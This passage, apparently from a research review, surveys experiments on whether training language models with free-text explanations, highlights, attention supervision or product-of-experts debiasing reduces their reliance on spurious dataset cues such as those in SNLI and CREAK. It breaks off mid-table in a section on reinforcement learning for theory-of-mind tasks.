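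The two negative correlations need more careful interpretation. For the embedding cluster on CREAK, if the cue and the answers are both evenly split, −0.427 would mean that the model answered "true" for about 29% of the claims with the cue and 71% of those without it. Every training claim with the cue was true, so it's hard to see how a model could learn the reverse. Ludan and colleagues mention that the clustering program numbers its two clusters arbitrarily, so the numbers may have switched between runs, which would flip the sign.

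The accuracy figures support this explanation. If the sign is flipped, the model got about 96% of the claims right when the cluster pointed to the correct answer and 53% when it pointed to the wrong one, as expected of a model that relies on a cue. The sign as reported would mean that the model did almost perfectly on the claims where its training was misleading.

A correlation of −0.427 shows as much dependence on the cluster as +0.427. When absolute values are averaged, the correlation with permuted explanations is 0.40 for CREAK and 0.34 for e-SNLI. Both are higher than with true explanations but lower than the label-only model's 0.57 and 0.43. The paper's averages let positive and negative values cancel, which makes permuted explanations appear to protect against cues better (0.116 and 0.134) than true ones (0.253 and 0.192). For the present-tense cue, permuted explanations didn't reduce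 the correlation at all.

### Why one kind of mismatch hurt and the other helped

The two ways of mismatching explanations remove different amounts of information. In a within-label permutation, the explanation is irrelevant to the input but still fits the label. Ross and colleagues don't mention restricting their shuffle this way, so about two thirds of their shuffled rationales probably supported a different label than the one they were attached to.

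In the toy case with mammals and birds, a within-label permutation might attach "A cow is a mammal" to a caption about a dog. A model that reads the animal in the caption then predicts the name in the explanation no better than one that relies on the full stop, so by that argument permuted explanations shouldn't help at all.

The output order matters too. The models in the shuffling experiment gave the label first, so the shuffled text could affect the label only through the shared parameters, and they learned mostly noise from it. Davinci wrote the explanation first, so it had to infer the label to write the right kind of explanation. Permuted explanations therefore train an explanation-first model on the label twice, once through the explanation and once directly.

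This explains why permuted explanations might do little harm, but not why they would help. Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant explanations distract the model until it "forgets" the cue, and leave testing this to later work. Alternatively, the extra text may slow learning in general, which is useful when the easiest thing to learn is a perfect but misleading cue. Without a planted cue, permuted explanations raised accuracy by 2.0 points on CREAK and lowered it by 1.6 on e-SNLI, both within sampling error. Any benefit therefore seems to depend on a strong cue, which the shuffling experiment didn't have.

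Model size may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Shuffled rationales lowered BART-base's score on the ordinary test set by 4.7 points, but lowered the scores of BART-large and T5-large by less than one point each. Davinci is far larger than all three. No model went through both procedures, so the effects of the permutation method, output order, cue and size can't be separated.

### Scrambled words and missing words

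*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* separates output order from the other factors, though it measures only ordinary accuracy. The experimenters trained three small models on rationales that a larger model, Mistral-7B, wrote for three sets of multiple-choice questions. They scrambled the words within each rationale rather than swapping rationales between questions, so each question kept the words of its own rationale.

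When the rationale came before the label, scrambling it lowered accuracy by 25 to 54 points. GPT-2, for example, fell from 67.2% to 34.6% on CommonsenseQA, while a label-only model scored 63.1%. On a dataset with only two options per question, one model scored 20.5%, which is worse than guessing, so probably many of its outputs contained no valid answer. When the rationale came after the label, scrambling it lowered accuracy by at most three points, and GPT-2 still scored 69.6% on CommonsenseQA.

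Label-first models also did about as well when each rationale, averaging 36 tokens, was cut to the 15 that most influenced the label in a separate model. However, using 15 words similar in meaning to the correct answer worked only about as well as labels alone for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA (63.8% against 63.1%). The words apparently have to connect a particular question to its answer. That fits the losses from shuffled rationales, whose words belong to another example.

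The 15 words that people judged necessary worked less well than those chosen automatically. On questions about physical processes, they raised GPT-2's accuracy from 59.1% to 67.1%, while the automatically chosen words raised it to 71.3%. So people's judgment of which words matter is not a reliable guide to which words help a model learn. But ordinary accuracy can also rise because a word reinforces a shortcut, so these results don't show which words would make a model more robust.

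### Explaining the right answer or the wrong ones

The ECQA dataset has three kinds of human rationales for each CommonsenseQA question: one for why the right answer is right, one for why each other option is wrong, and one that combines both in a single paragraph. For a question about where to get a dog, the first rationale is that a pet store sells animals. The second is that dogs outside are usually strays, the neighbor's dog belongs to the neighbor, and a rug is a floor covering.

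Ross and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 questions with each kind of explanation. The table gives accuracy on the hard subset as a percentage for label-only training, followed by the changes from that baseline in percentage points, with standard errors. "Cut" means that rationales longer than 96 tokens were shortened.

| Model | Label-only | Right answer | Wrong options | Both | Wrong options, cut | Both, cut |
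|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 33.6 | +1.4 ± 0.8 | −2.5 ± 1.2 | +0.3 ± 1.2 | −2.2 ± 0.8 | −0.6 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 29.2 | +0.9 ± 1.5 | +0.8 ± 1.1 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +0.9 ± 0.6 | +2.9 ± 0.6 |
| BART-large | 49.0 | +2.2 ± 1.0 | −3.7 ± 1.8 | −1.7 ± 1.2 | −1.7 ± 0.5 | −1.1 ± 2.7 |
| T5-large | 61.5 | +2.0 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.5 | +1.6 ± 1.3 | −1.6 ± 0.7 | +1.7 ± 0.9 |

Explaining the right answer helped BART-large 5.9 points more than explaining the wrong options, with a standard error of about 2.1. This is surprising because earlier studies had found that explanations that contrast an answer with its alternatives are helpful. GPT-2 medium was an exception and gained most from rationales that combined the two.

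Length is an obvious alternative explanation. Rationales about the right answer average 29 tokens, those about the wrong options 60, and the combined ones 62. The cut to 96 tokens was meant to rule this out, because no training rationale about the right answer was longer than that. But the cut only equalizes the maximum length. Most rationales that discuss wrong options are already shorter than 96 tokens, so their average after cutting is probably still far above 29.

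The uncut rationales provide a better control, because the ones about the wrong options and the combined ones have nearly the same average length. All four models still did better with the combined ones, by 1.3 to 2.9 points on the hard subset and by about 2 points on the whole test set. So the content seems to matter, at least for accuracy.

There is much less evidence that the quality of the explanations affects how much models rely on shortcuts. On the whole test set, BART-large's score changed by +2.2 points with explanations of the right answer, −4.1 with explanations of the wrong options and −2.3 with both, and it changed about as much on the hard subset. The gap between easy and hard questions shrank by 1 to 3 points with all three kinds of explanation, but each reduction is smaller than its standard error. The hard subset also depends on a list of artifacts that may consist largely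 of chance correlations. The experiment shows that some explanations are better for learning the task, but it doesn't establish whether any of them makes the model rely less on misleading words.

Ross and colleagues suggest that rationales help more when their topic is closer to the right answer, which would explain why descriptions of rugs and strays do little to teach a model about pet stores. The ranking of the three kinds of rationale fits this explanation for most of the models, but nobody has varied topical relevance while keeping everything else the same.

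### Explanations that give the label away

An accurate explanation can still teach a model very little. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that an explanation leaks if a T5 model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E leak.

A good explanation usually makes the answer clear, so leaking the label isn't a fault in itself. The e-SNLI explanation about holding a stick points to contradiction but also gives the reason, while an explanation that a post "does not imply anything offensive" gives only the label. Some of Davinci's outputs on CREAK also give only the label. After training with explanations, the model rejected a claim that the economist Alan Greenspan was a comedian on the grounds that it was "in no way true or factual in any basis", which would fit any false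 claim.

To separate the two, Hase and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the answer beyond what the input already reveals. For each item, the score is

(1 if the observer is right with the input and the explanation, else 0) − (1 if the observer is right with the input alone, else 0)

This score is the mean of two averages, one over leaking explanations and one over non-leaking explanations. The observer is another T5 model. Human explanations scored 4.3 points on SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E, so they contain useful information beyond the label. On e-SNLI, though, the 3% of explanations that don't leak determine half of the score.

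Some human explanations are misleading or irrelevant. One question in the CoS-E dataset asks when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. In a later version of CoS-E, about 20% of the explanations come from a small set of duplicates that have nothing to do with the question.

Crowd workers who rated explanations from 1 to 5 preferred those that leak the label. On SNLI, the average rating was 3.21 when the explanation alone gave the answer away and 3.02 when it didn't. Leakage also predicted ratings better than whether the explanation helped the observer when combined with the input. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation would be useful for training. Hase and colleagues suspect that models also favor leaked labels, and that they pick up the label in human explanations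 and neglect the rest. None of their four methods for training T5 on explanations changed its accuracy significantly, which is consistent with this suspicion but doesn't test it.

If their suspicion is right, leakage could be a particular problem for rationale-first models, which can use a cue to choose a generic justification and then predict the label from it. Shuffling explanations among examples with the same label comes close to testing the extreme case, because the shuffled explanations reveal the label but nothing else about the input. On average, shuffled explanations provided about 28% of the accuracy benefit of true explanations. This suggests most of the benefit came from information specific to each example, though the share is very uncertain because there were so few training runs.

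Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help an observer but don't leak. For one model on CoS-E, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, without a significant change in accuracy. They didn't test whether less leakage makes a model more robust.

An explanation's value also depends on how a model uses it. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful? (2023)* proposes a score that adds two changes in accuracy. The first is the change from fine-tuning and testing a model with explanations rather than without them. The second is the change from giving explanations only at test time to a model fine-tuned without them. An explanation that lowers the second model's accuracy can therefore still score well if it helps the first model enough. But both parts give the model explanations at test time, so the score doesn't measure whether learning to write them would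 help.

### Explanations written by a model

Most datasets have no human explanations, so it matters whether a model can supply them. Ludan and colleagues started with ten human explanations and had Davinci write the rest. For each new example, they showed Davinci the true label and ten explained examples, asked for an explanation, and added the result to the pool of demonstrations for later prompts. They then fine-tuned Davinci on the resulting dataset.

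| | CREAK, human-written | CREAK, model-written | e-SNLI, human-written | e-SNLI, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over label-only (points) | 10.0 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Reduction in correlation with the cue | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.316 | 0.223 |

These are averages over four planted cues. If the results for the cues are independent, sampling error alone gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of about 1.3 points. The two kinds of explanation are therefore indistinguishable on CREAK, but the human ones were probably somewhat better on e-SNLI.

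Davinci wrote the explanations it was trained on, with no outside help apart from the labels and ten human examples. So the training probably led Davinci to use knowledge it already had when choosing the label, since it can't have worked mainly by adding new knowledge. Smaller models have less such knowledge, which may be one reason they benefited less.

But Davinci had an important advantage in being given the true label. Like the e-SNLI annotators, it only had to justify a correct answer. Without the label, some of its explanations would have argued for the wrong answer. Ludan and colleagues don't report how many of the explanations were good, so their results don't show how many bad ones the method can tolerate.

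### Noisy rationales from a larger model

Errors are common when a small model learns from the rationales of a larger one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that if a rationale doesn't support its answer, the small model learns to get the answer directly from the question without using the rationale. In one of their examples, a desk holds a fuchsia dog leash and the question is whether the leash is turquoise. A model trained in the standard way writes that the leash is fuchsia but answers yes.

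Their method trains the small model on two tasks. In one, it writes a correct rationale, a statement that the rationale is right, and the answer. In the other, it receives the question with a wrong rationale and writes a correct one, without giving an answer. A rationale counts as correct if it led the larger model to the right answer, which is only a rough test.

To deal with rationales that pass this test but are still bad, the training also gives each example a weight. If L_r is the loss on the rationale, L_a the loss on the answer and τ a constant, the weight is proportional to

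exp(−(L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|) / τ)

The sum in the inner brackets is twice the larger of the two losses, so an example gets less weight if either its rationale or its answer is hard to predict. With τ = 5, the value used for most of the models, an example whose larger loss is 2 gets about 67% of the weight of one whose larger loss is 1.

Xie and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on rationales from ChatGPT for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on held-out questions from the same tasks was

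- 58.5% with standard training,
- 60.9% with the weights alone,
- 63.1% with the two tasks alone, and
- 69.8% with both.

The test set has about 1,300 questions, so the 2.4-point gain from the weights alone is within sampling error, but the combined gain is not. Accuracy also rose by 5 to 10 points on all four test sets from other sources. Compared with the best earlier method, average accuracy over all five test sets was 3.0 points higher for LLaMA2-7B but 0.4 points lower for another model, Mistral-7B.

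ChatGPT and GPT-4 also judged whether the small model's rationales supported its answers. On average, they judged that the rationales did so in 81.2% of cases, compared with 74.2% after standard training. This doesn't show that the answers came from the rationales, because a model that guesses from a cue and writes a matching rationale would also do well on this test.

Despite the paper's title, these experiments don't measure reliance on spurious correlations. They include no planted cue, no hard subset and no model trained on labels alone. The weights might strengthen a model's reliance on a cue, because a model that has started to use one will have a high loss on examples that contradict it, and the method gives those examples less weight. In other experiments, which did plant a cue, replacing 5% of the training data with such counterexamples was about as effective as adding explanations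 to all of it.

### What has been tested and what is conjecture

The tested properties differ in how closely the tests relate to shortcuts.

| Property of the explanation | Result | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to its example | Mismatched explanations are worse than true ones (Ross and colleagues, Ludan and colleagues) | Robustness, with natural and planted cues |
| A person wrote it | Makes little difference if the writing model knows the label (Ludan and colleagues) | Robustness, with planted cues |
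| It explains the right answer instead of the wrong options | Better in most models (Ross and colleagues) | Mostly general accuracy |
| Its words are in a sensible order | Matters only if the rationale comes first (*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*) | Ordinary accuracy |

These studies don't show whether errors in the explanations matter. Zhou and Tan's models generated many bad explanations and performed poorly, but none of the studies added a known share of wrong explanations to the training data and measured the effect on a model's reliance on a spurious cue.

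The roles of topical relevance, leakage and distraction are still conjectures. The toy calculation implies that explanations protect better when examples with the same label have many different reasons, but this has not been tested directly in language models. The results with simulated agents suggest that explanations that repeat a cue such as "nobody" reduce robustness, but it is unclear whether this happens in language models. A test would need two sets of explanations for the same examples, one that names a planted cue and one that avoids it.

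## How highlights and other training remedies compare

Because e-SNLI contains both highlights and free-text explanations, it can be used to test whether the sentences add anything to the marked words. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT with each kind, without asking it to write explanations. Validation accuracy rose from 89.89% to 90.41% with highlights, 90.35% with free text and 90.46% with both. But their method reduces a free-text explanation to the words it shares with the input, which discards what the sentence says about how those words are connected. The result shows that pointing to the relevant words is enough for a gain, but the experiment did not test whether writing explanations adds anything further.

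### Pulling attention toward the marked words

BERT computes each token's representation as a weighted average of information from all the tokens, using weights called attention. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. BERT predicts the label from a special token at the start of the input, so the attention from that token roughly indicates which words affect the label. Attention supervision adds a loss that increases these weights on words that people marked.

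In one item, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The explanation is that a dog can't be sleeping while he swims. Leaving out function words, the explanation shares four tokens with the input: "dog" in each sentence, "swims" and "sleeping". Each gets a target weight d of 1/4, and all other tokens get zero. If a is the actual weight and H is the number of supervised heads, then

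total loss = label loss + (λ / H) · Σ (a − d)²

where the sum runs over all supervised heads and all tokens, and λ sets the strength of the supervision. A head that puts all its attention on a full stop adds 4 × (1/4)² + 1² = 1.25 to the sum, while one that divides it evenly among the four words adds nothing.

Stacey and colleagues trained on all of SNLI and got the best results by supervising only three heads in the last layer. As a control, they shuffled the target weights within each sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 25 training runs for the first two columns.

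| Test data | Labels only | Supervised attention | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI, average of two sets | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | not reported |

If the harder items make up a third of the test set, the other items improved by only about 0.2 points, compared with 0.79 for the harder ones. The gain is therefore small but concentrated on the items where artifacts mislead. Supervising all 12 heads in the last layer also raised the share of attention on the premise and the marker after it from 23% to 51%. A model that uses the premise more should depend less on cues in the hypothesis.

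Shuffled targets did worse than no supervision, as shuffled free-text rationales mostly did. So in this experiment, it mattered which words the targets marked.

### Random words as a control

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, ran a similar control and got a different result. They trained BERT and a newer relative, DeBERTa, on film reviews, hate speech and statements of opinion. For each text, they compared human highlights with an equal number of random tokens, taken from outside the highlights where possible. The random tokens often improved performance about as much as the highlights, on both ordinary test data and data from other sources. The gains were largest with only 100 or 200 training examples.

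They suspect that the extra loss acts as noise and keeps the model from overfitting. To check this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can only memorise. Without attention supervision, BERT began to memorise the labels after about 100 steps, but it didn't when it was also trained to attend to either highlights or random tokens.

This might explain why random targets helped here but hurt on SNLI. Models overfit a lot when trained on a few hundred examples but much less on 550,000, where the noise may only interfere with learning. Neither study tested this explanation.

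To test reliance on shortcuts, Herrewijnen and colleagues added a punctuation cue to 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. In the modified reviews, sentences ended with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation flipped, so that it pointed to the wrong label.

The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. It ranges from 0 if every answer is wrong to 1 if every answer is right. Each cell lists the scores for no attention supervision, supervision with random tokens and supervision with human highlights, each averaged over three runs. The BERT models were trained with a squared-error loss for attention, and the DeBERTa models with an absolute-error loss.

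| Reviews with the cue | Test reviews | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | unmodified | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.94 / 0.89 |
| 25% | flipped | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.73 |
| 50% | unmodified | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 50% | flipped | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.21 / 0.30 |
| 75% | unmodified | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| 75% | flipped | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.20 / 0.37 |

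On flipped reviews, human highlights did better than random tokens in every row. The random tokens never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of target directed attention away from the cue. The advantage of highlights must therefore come from the words they mark.

But this benefit can be very limited, as BERT's results with 75% modified reviews show. Highlights raised its score on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, so it had learned to recognise sentiment from the words. On flipped reviews, where the words and the punctuation disagree, its predictions still matched the punctuation almost every time. A network in the toy case with mammals and birds could fail in the same way.

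The results also depend on the loss. With squared error, DeBERTa scored the same with highlights as with random tokens in every condition. Increasing the weight of the attention loss made highlights more effective on flipped reviews.

### Hiding the rest of the input

Attention supervision leaves the whole text available to the model, whereas in a select-then-predict pipeline, one model selects part of the input and a second predicts the label from that part alone. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether such pipelines protect against distracting text. They added a misleading sentence to each test input, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance.

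The table shows scores, in percent, before and after the addition. The pipelines are all of one type and were trained either on labels alone or on labels and human highlights. Human highlights were not available for the reviews.

| Dataset | Whole input | Pipeline, labels only | Pipeline, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC (question answering) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
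| SQuAD (question answering, F1) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

Under attack, the pipeline trained on labels lost less than the whole-input model on four of the five datasets, though on SQuAD it still scored lower. Chen and colleagues report that supervision with highlights made the drops larger. This was mostly because the supervised pipeline started from a higher score. After the attack, the two pipelines were within 1.2 points of each other on all three datasets where they were compared. Highlights therefore improved performance on clean text but made little difference under attack.

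Selection can fail, as it did on the hotel reviews, where the task was to judge a hotel's cleanliness. When the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", the pipeline selected that adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned which words predict the label, but not how to distinguish words about the hotel from words about something else.

A model that resists added text may still rely on an artifact. The distracting sentences appeared only at test time, so training never rewarded the model for using them. An artifact does predict the label in training, so training can reward the selecting model for choosing it. In SNLI, "nobody" strongly predicts contradiction, so the selecting model could choose it and pass little else to the second model. Human highlights may not prevent this, since they would probably include "nobody" too. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization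 Models* (2024) also found that attacks can make these pipelines select spurious correlations, even after training on human highlights.

### Marked regions in images

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) tested explanations on small image classifiers, using training data in which a planted cue perfectly predicted the label. In one task, the classifier had to distinguish drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which have round ones. The explanation marked the part of the head that shows the difference. In the spurious version of the training data, every fox image had a small square in the top left corner, and every cat image had one in the top right.

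One method alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second adjusts an extra layer so that the features from the full image resemble those from the marked region alone. Both steps use the same images, but separating the steps prevents the two losses from updating the network in opposing directions at once.

With 1,000 drawings and no squares, accuracy was 83.7% with labels only and 90.3% with explanations. After training with squares, accuracy on clean drawings fell to 60.1% with labels only and 72.8% with explanations. Explanations helped, but the network trained with them still lost 17.5 points to the shortcut. With squares and explanations, the network had already reached 72.9% after training on 50 drawings, so more data didn't help.

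The gain on photographs of two bird species is weaker evidence about shortcuts. With 60 photographs, explanations raised accuracy from 69.8% to 87.8% with planted squares and from 68.4% to 86.0% without them. The squares did no measurable harm, so the explanations must have helped with the task itself.

### Product of experts

The methods above show a model what to use. Product of experts instead discourages it from learning a particular shortcut, and it needs no explanations. It works as follows:

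1. Train a weak model that can use only the artifact, such as a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and then freeze it.
2. For each training example, multiply the weak model's probability for each label by the main model's probability, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) writes this as softmax(log p + log b), where p and b are the main and weak models' probabilities.
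3. Compute the loss from the combined probabilities, but update only the main model.
4. At test time, use the main model alone.

Suppose 90% of hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, 5% are neutral and 5% are entailments, and the weak model has learned these proportions. A main model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of 1/3, while one that has learned the shortcut gives the same probabilities as the weak model. If both models use the shortcut, the combined probability of contradiction is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or 0.994.

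| Main model | Loss on contradictions | Loss on other examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, nothing learned | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary training, shortcut learned | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts, nothing learned | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Product of experts, shortcut learned | 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.58 |

In ordinary training, learning the shortcut reduces the average loss from 1.10 to 0.39. With product of experts, the weak model already provides that reduction, and if the main model learns the shortcut too, the loss rises to 0.58. To get below 0.39, the main model has to use the premise.

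In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), this method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. Some loss on ordinary data is expected, because the artifact helps there. Simply giving less weight to examples that the weak model gets right did slightly better, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI.

A recent result on SNLI is harder to interpret. Mathew reports that debiasing reduced a model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%. But the paper gives two conflicting figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The 57.7% figure can't be right for this comparison, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 46.8% of the items. If the 45.8% figure is right, a perfect model would also agree with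 the hypothesis-only model on 45.8% of the items, so the debiased model is already close to that target.

The method reweights the examples, although the paper calls it product of experts. It gives an example less weight whenever the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong. The caption about an empty pool, from which "Nobody is in a pool" follows, would therefore count less, even though examples like it expose the shortcut and have the largest loss in the calculation above.

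### What each remedy requires

Product of experts usually requires someone to know the artifact well enough to build a weak model of it. Choosing the wrong artifact limits the benefit. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) found that BERT was already fairly robust to hypothesis-only artifacts in MNLI but more vulnerable to word overlap.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this requirement by using a weak learner that isn't designed around a particular artifact, assuming it will mostly pick up shortcuts. This also improved results on HANS, though results on ordinary data were slightly worse. But a weak learner can pick up useful information too, and the paper suggests that this happened in question answering, where discouraging everything the weak learner picked up may have been excessive.

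Training on explanations doesn't require anyone to know what the artifact is, but it does require explanations that refer to something else. Explanation training and product of experts may also suit different cues. In product of experts, the main model has more to learn from when the training data contain counterexamples to the cue. If the cue predicts every training label perfectly, the weak model's predictions already bring the combined loss close to zero, so the main model has little left to learn from. Free-text explanations helped most with such cues in the experiments of Ludan and colleagues.

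### Ignoring a cue and judging it

A model that ignores a misleading feature may also ignore it when it matters. For example, the word "nobody" is essential to why "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool, even though the word alone doesn't justify the label "contradiction".

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies a similar problem with hints in prompts, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way with and without the hint. The paper compares four versions of it on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each version matches a different thing between the two prompts, either the model's output text, its internal activations, its attention patterns or how often it gives the suggested answer.

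All four remedies made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they reduced the influence of correct hints about as much. One test used questions that a model got wrong without a hint, and added a hint suggesting either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less, and the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by −2 to +7 percentage points.

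The training did little to encourage the models to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints named the correct answer, about what random guessing among five options would produce, and a model can minimise the loss by ignoring every hint. But when Gupta and colleagues changed one method's targets to account for whether the hint was correct, the training mostly became less effective rather than more selective.

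The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. All training hints came before the question. For hints of similar initial strength, matching activations in Llama removed 82% of the tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for hints placed after the options.

A robustness test that uses only misleading cues would miss the first problem, because a model that ignores every cue gets the same score as one that ignores cues only when they mislead. An NLI test should therefore include pairs where "nobody" is essential to the right label as well as pairs where it misleads. A test with planted cues that never carry real information can't distinguish the two kinds of model.

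### Comparisons on the same data

None of the studies discussed so far compares a self-rationalising model with supervised attention, product of experts and consistency training on the same data. Researchers could compare at least the first three on e-SNLI.

Stacey and colleagues compared supervised attention with LIREx, a pipeline that writes an explanation for each possible label before making its prediction. On the SNLI test set, LIREx gained 1.02 points over label-only BERT, while supervised attention gained 0.40. But on the harder items, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, LIREx gained only 0.03 points, compared with 0.79 for supervised attention. On MNLI, LIREx lost 0.85 points while supervised attention gained 0.88. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because LIREx has about four times as many parameters and uses several separate models instead of one that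 learns to explain its labels.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, compare training on reasoning steps to a remedy that replaces the events in each question with random letters, so that the model can't rely on familiar associations between them. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B to give either the answer alone or the reasoning steps followed by the answer. They tested on PrOntoQA, which requires logical deduction, and CLadder, which asks about cause and effect. The table gives accuracy on test questions with unusual combinations of events, after training on 90% of the data.

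| Training | PrOntoQA | CLadder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 58.0% | 86.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answer | 74.0% | 95.7% |
| Answer only, events replaced | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Reasoning steps and answer, events replaced | 93.0% | 94.6% |

On PrOntoQA, replacing the events helped about twice as much as adding reasoning steps, and doing both helped little more than replacing the events alone. On CLadder, the reasoning steps helped more. A likely reason is that familiar associations are the main obstacle in PrOntoQA, while CLadder's questions are hard even without them, so learning the steps improves performance on the task in general. Replacing the events also had an advantage over self-rationalisation, because another language model removed the misleading events from the test questions too.

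## Larger models trained to reason before answering

Many recent language models resemble large rationale-first models because they write out their reasoning before they answer, but a model can come to do this in three different ways.

| Practice | Source of the reasoning | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written rationales | people or another model | the rationale and the label |
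| Reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward | the model itself | whether the answer is right and in the required format |
| Explanations in the prompt | a few worked examples | no training |

Only fine-tuning on written rationales is self-rationalisation in the original sense, and the argument that explanations discourage shortcuts applies directly only to it.

### When training rewards only the answer

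Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each training question, the model writes eight responses, each with some reasoning and an answer. A response earns one point for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers, and one point if the answer is correct. Training then makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to

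advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Suppose all eight responses have the right format and two have the right answer. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

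The reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. In the toy case with mammals and birds, a model that relies on the full stop could write anything before "mammal" and still earn both points, so it is no longer penalized as it was with rationales. Reasoning can then protect against a shortcut only if it leads to the right answer more often than the shortcut does, which is impossible when the shortcut is always right.

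### An audit for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues trained their models on questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one story, Sophie and Frank see an onion in a box, Sophie leaves the room, and Frank moves the onion. A first-order question is whether Sophie thinks the onion is still in the box, while a second-order question is about what one character thinks another believes.

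Before training, the researchers checked eight datasets for shortcuts. They gave a language model a sample of questions with answers, asked it to suggest shortcuts, and turned each suggestion into a small program that they ran on other questions from the same dataset. A suggestion counted as a shortcut if its program beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by a statistically significant margin of at least 20 percentage points. A second check measured how much surface features, such as the length of an answer option, reveal about which option is correct.

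Four of the eight datasets failed. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about rooms, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other questions, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, these two rules answer 87% of the questions correctly (0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72) without considering what the characters believe. Hi-ToM has questions about nested beliefs, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks an object is. Naming the object's location at the moment the outermost character, here Nathan, leaves the scene is right 95% of the time.

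The audit is good at finding strong, simple rules, but a dataset can pass it and still contain many weak cues. For example, a rule based on "nobody is" in SNLI would fall far short of the 20-point threshold because the phrase is rare. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets that passed may contain undiscovered shortcuts.

### Training on data with a shortcut

To study how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. They trained one version by ordinary fine-tuning on labels alone and two by reinforcement learning, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

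| | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
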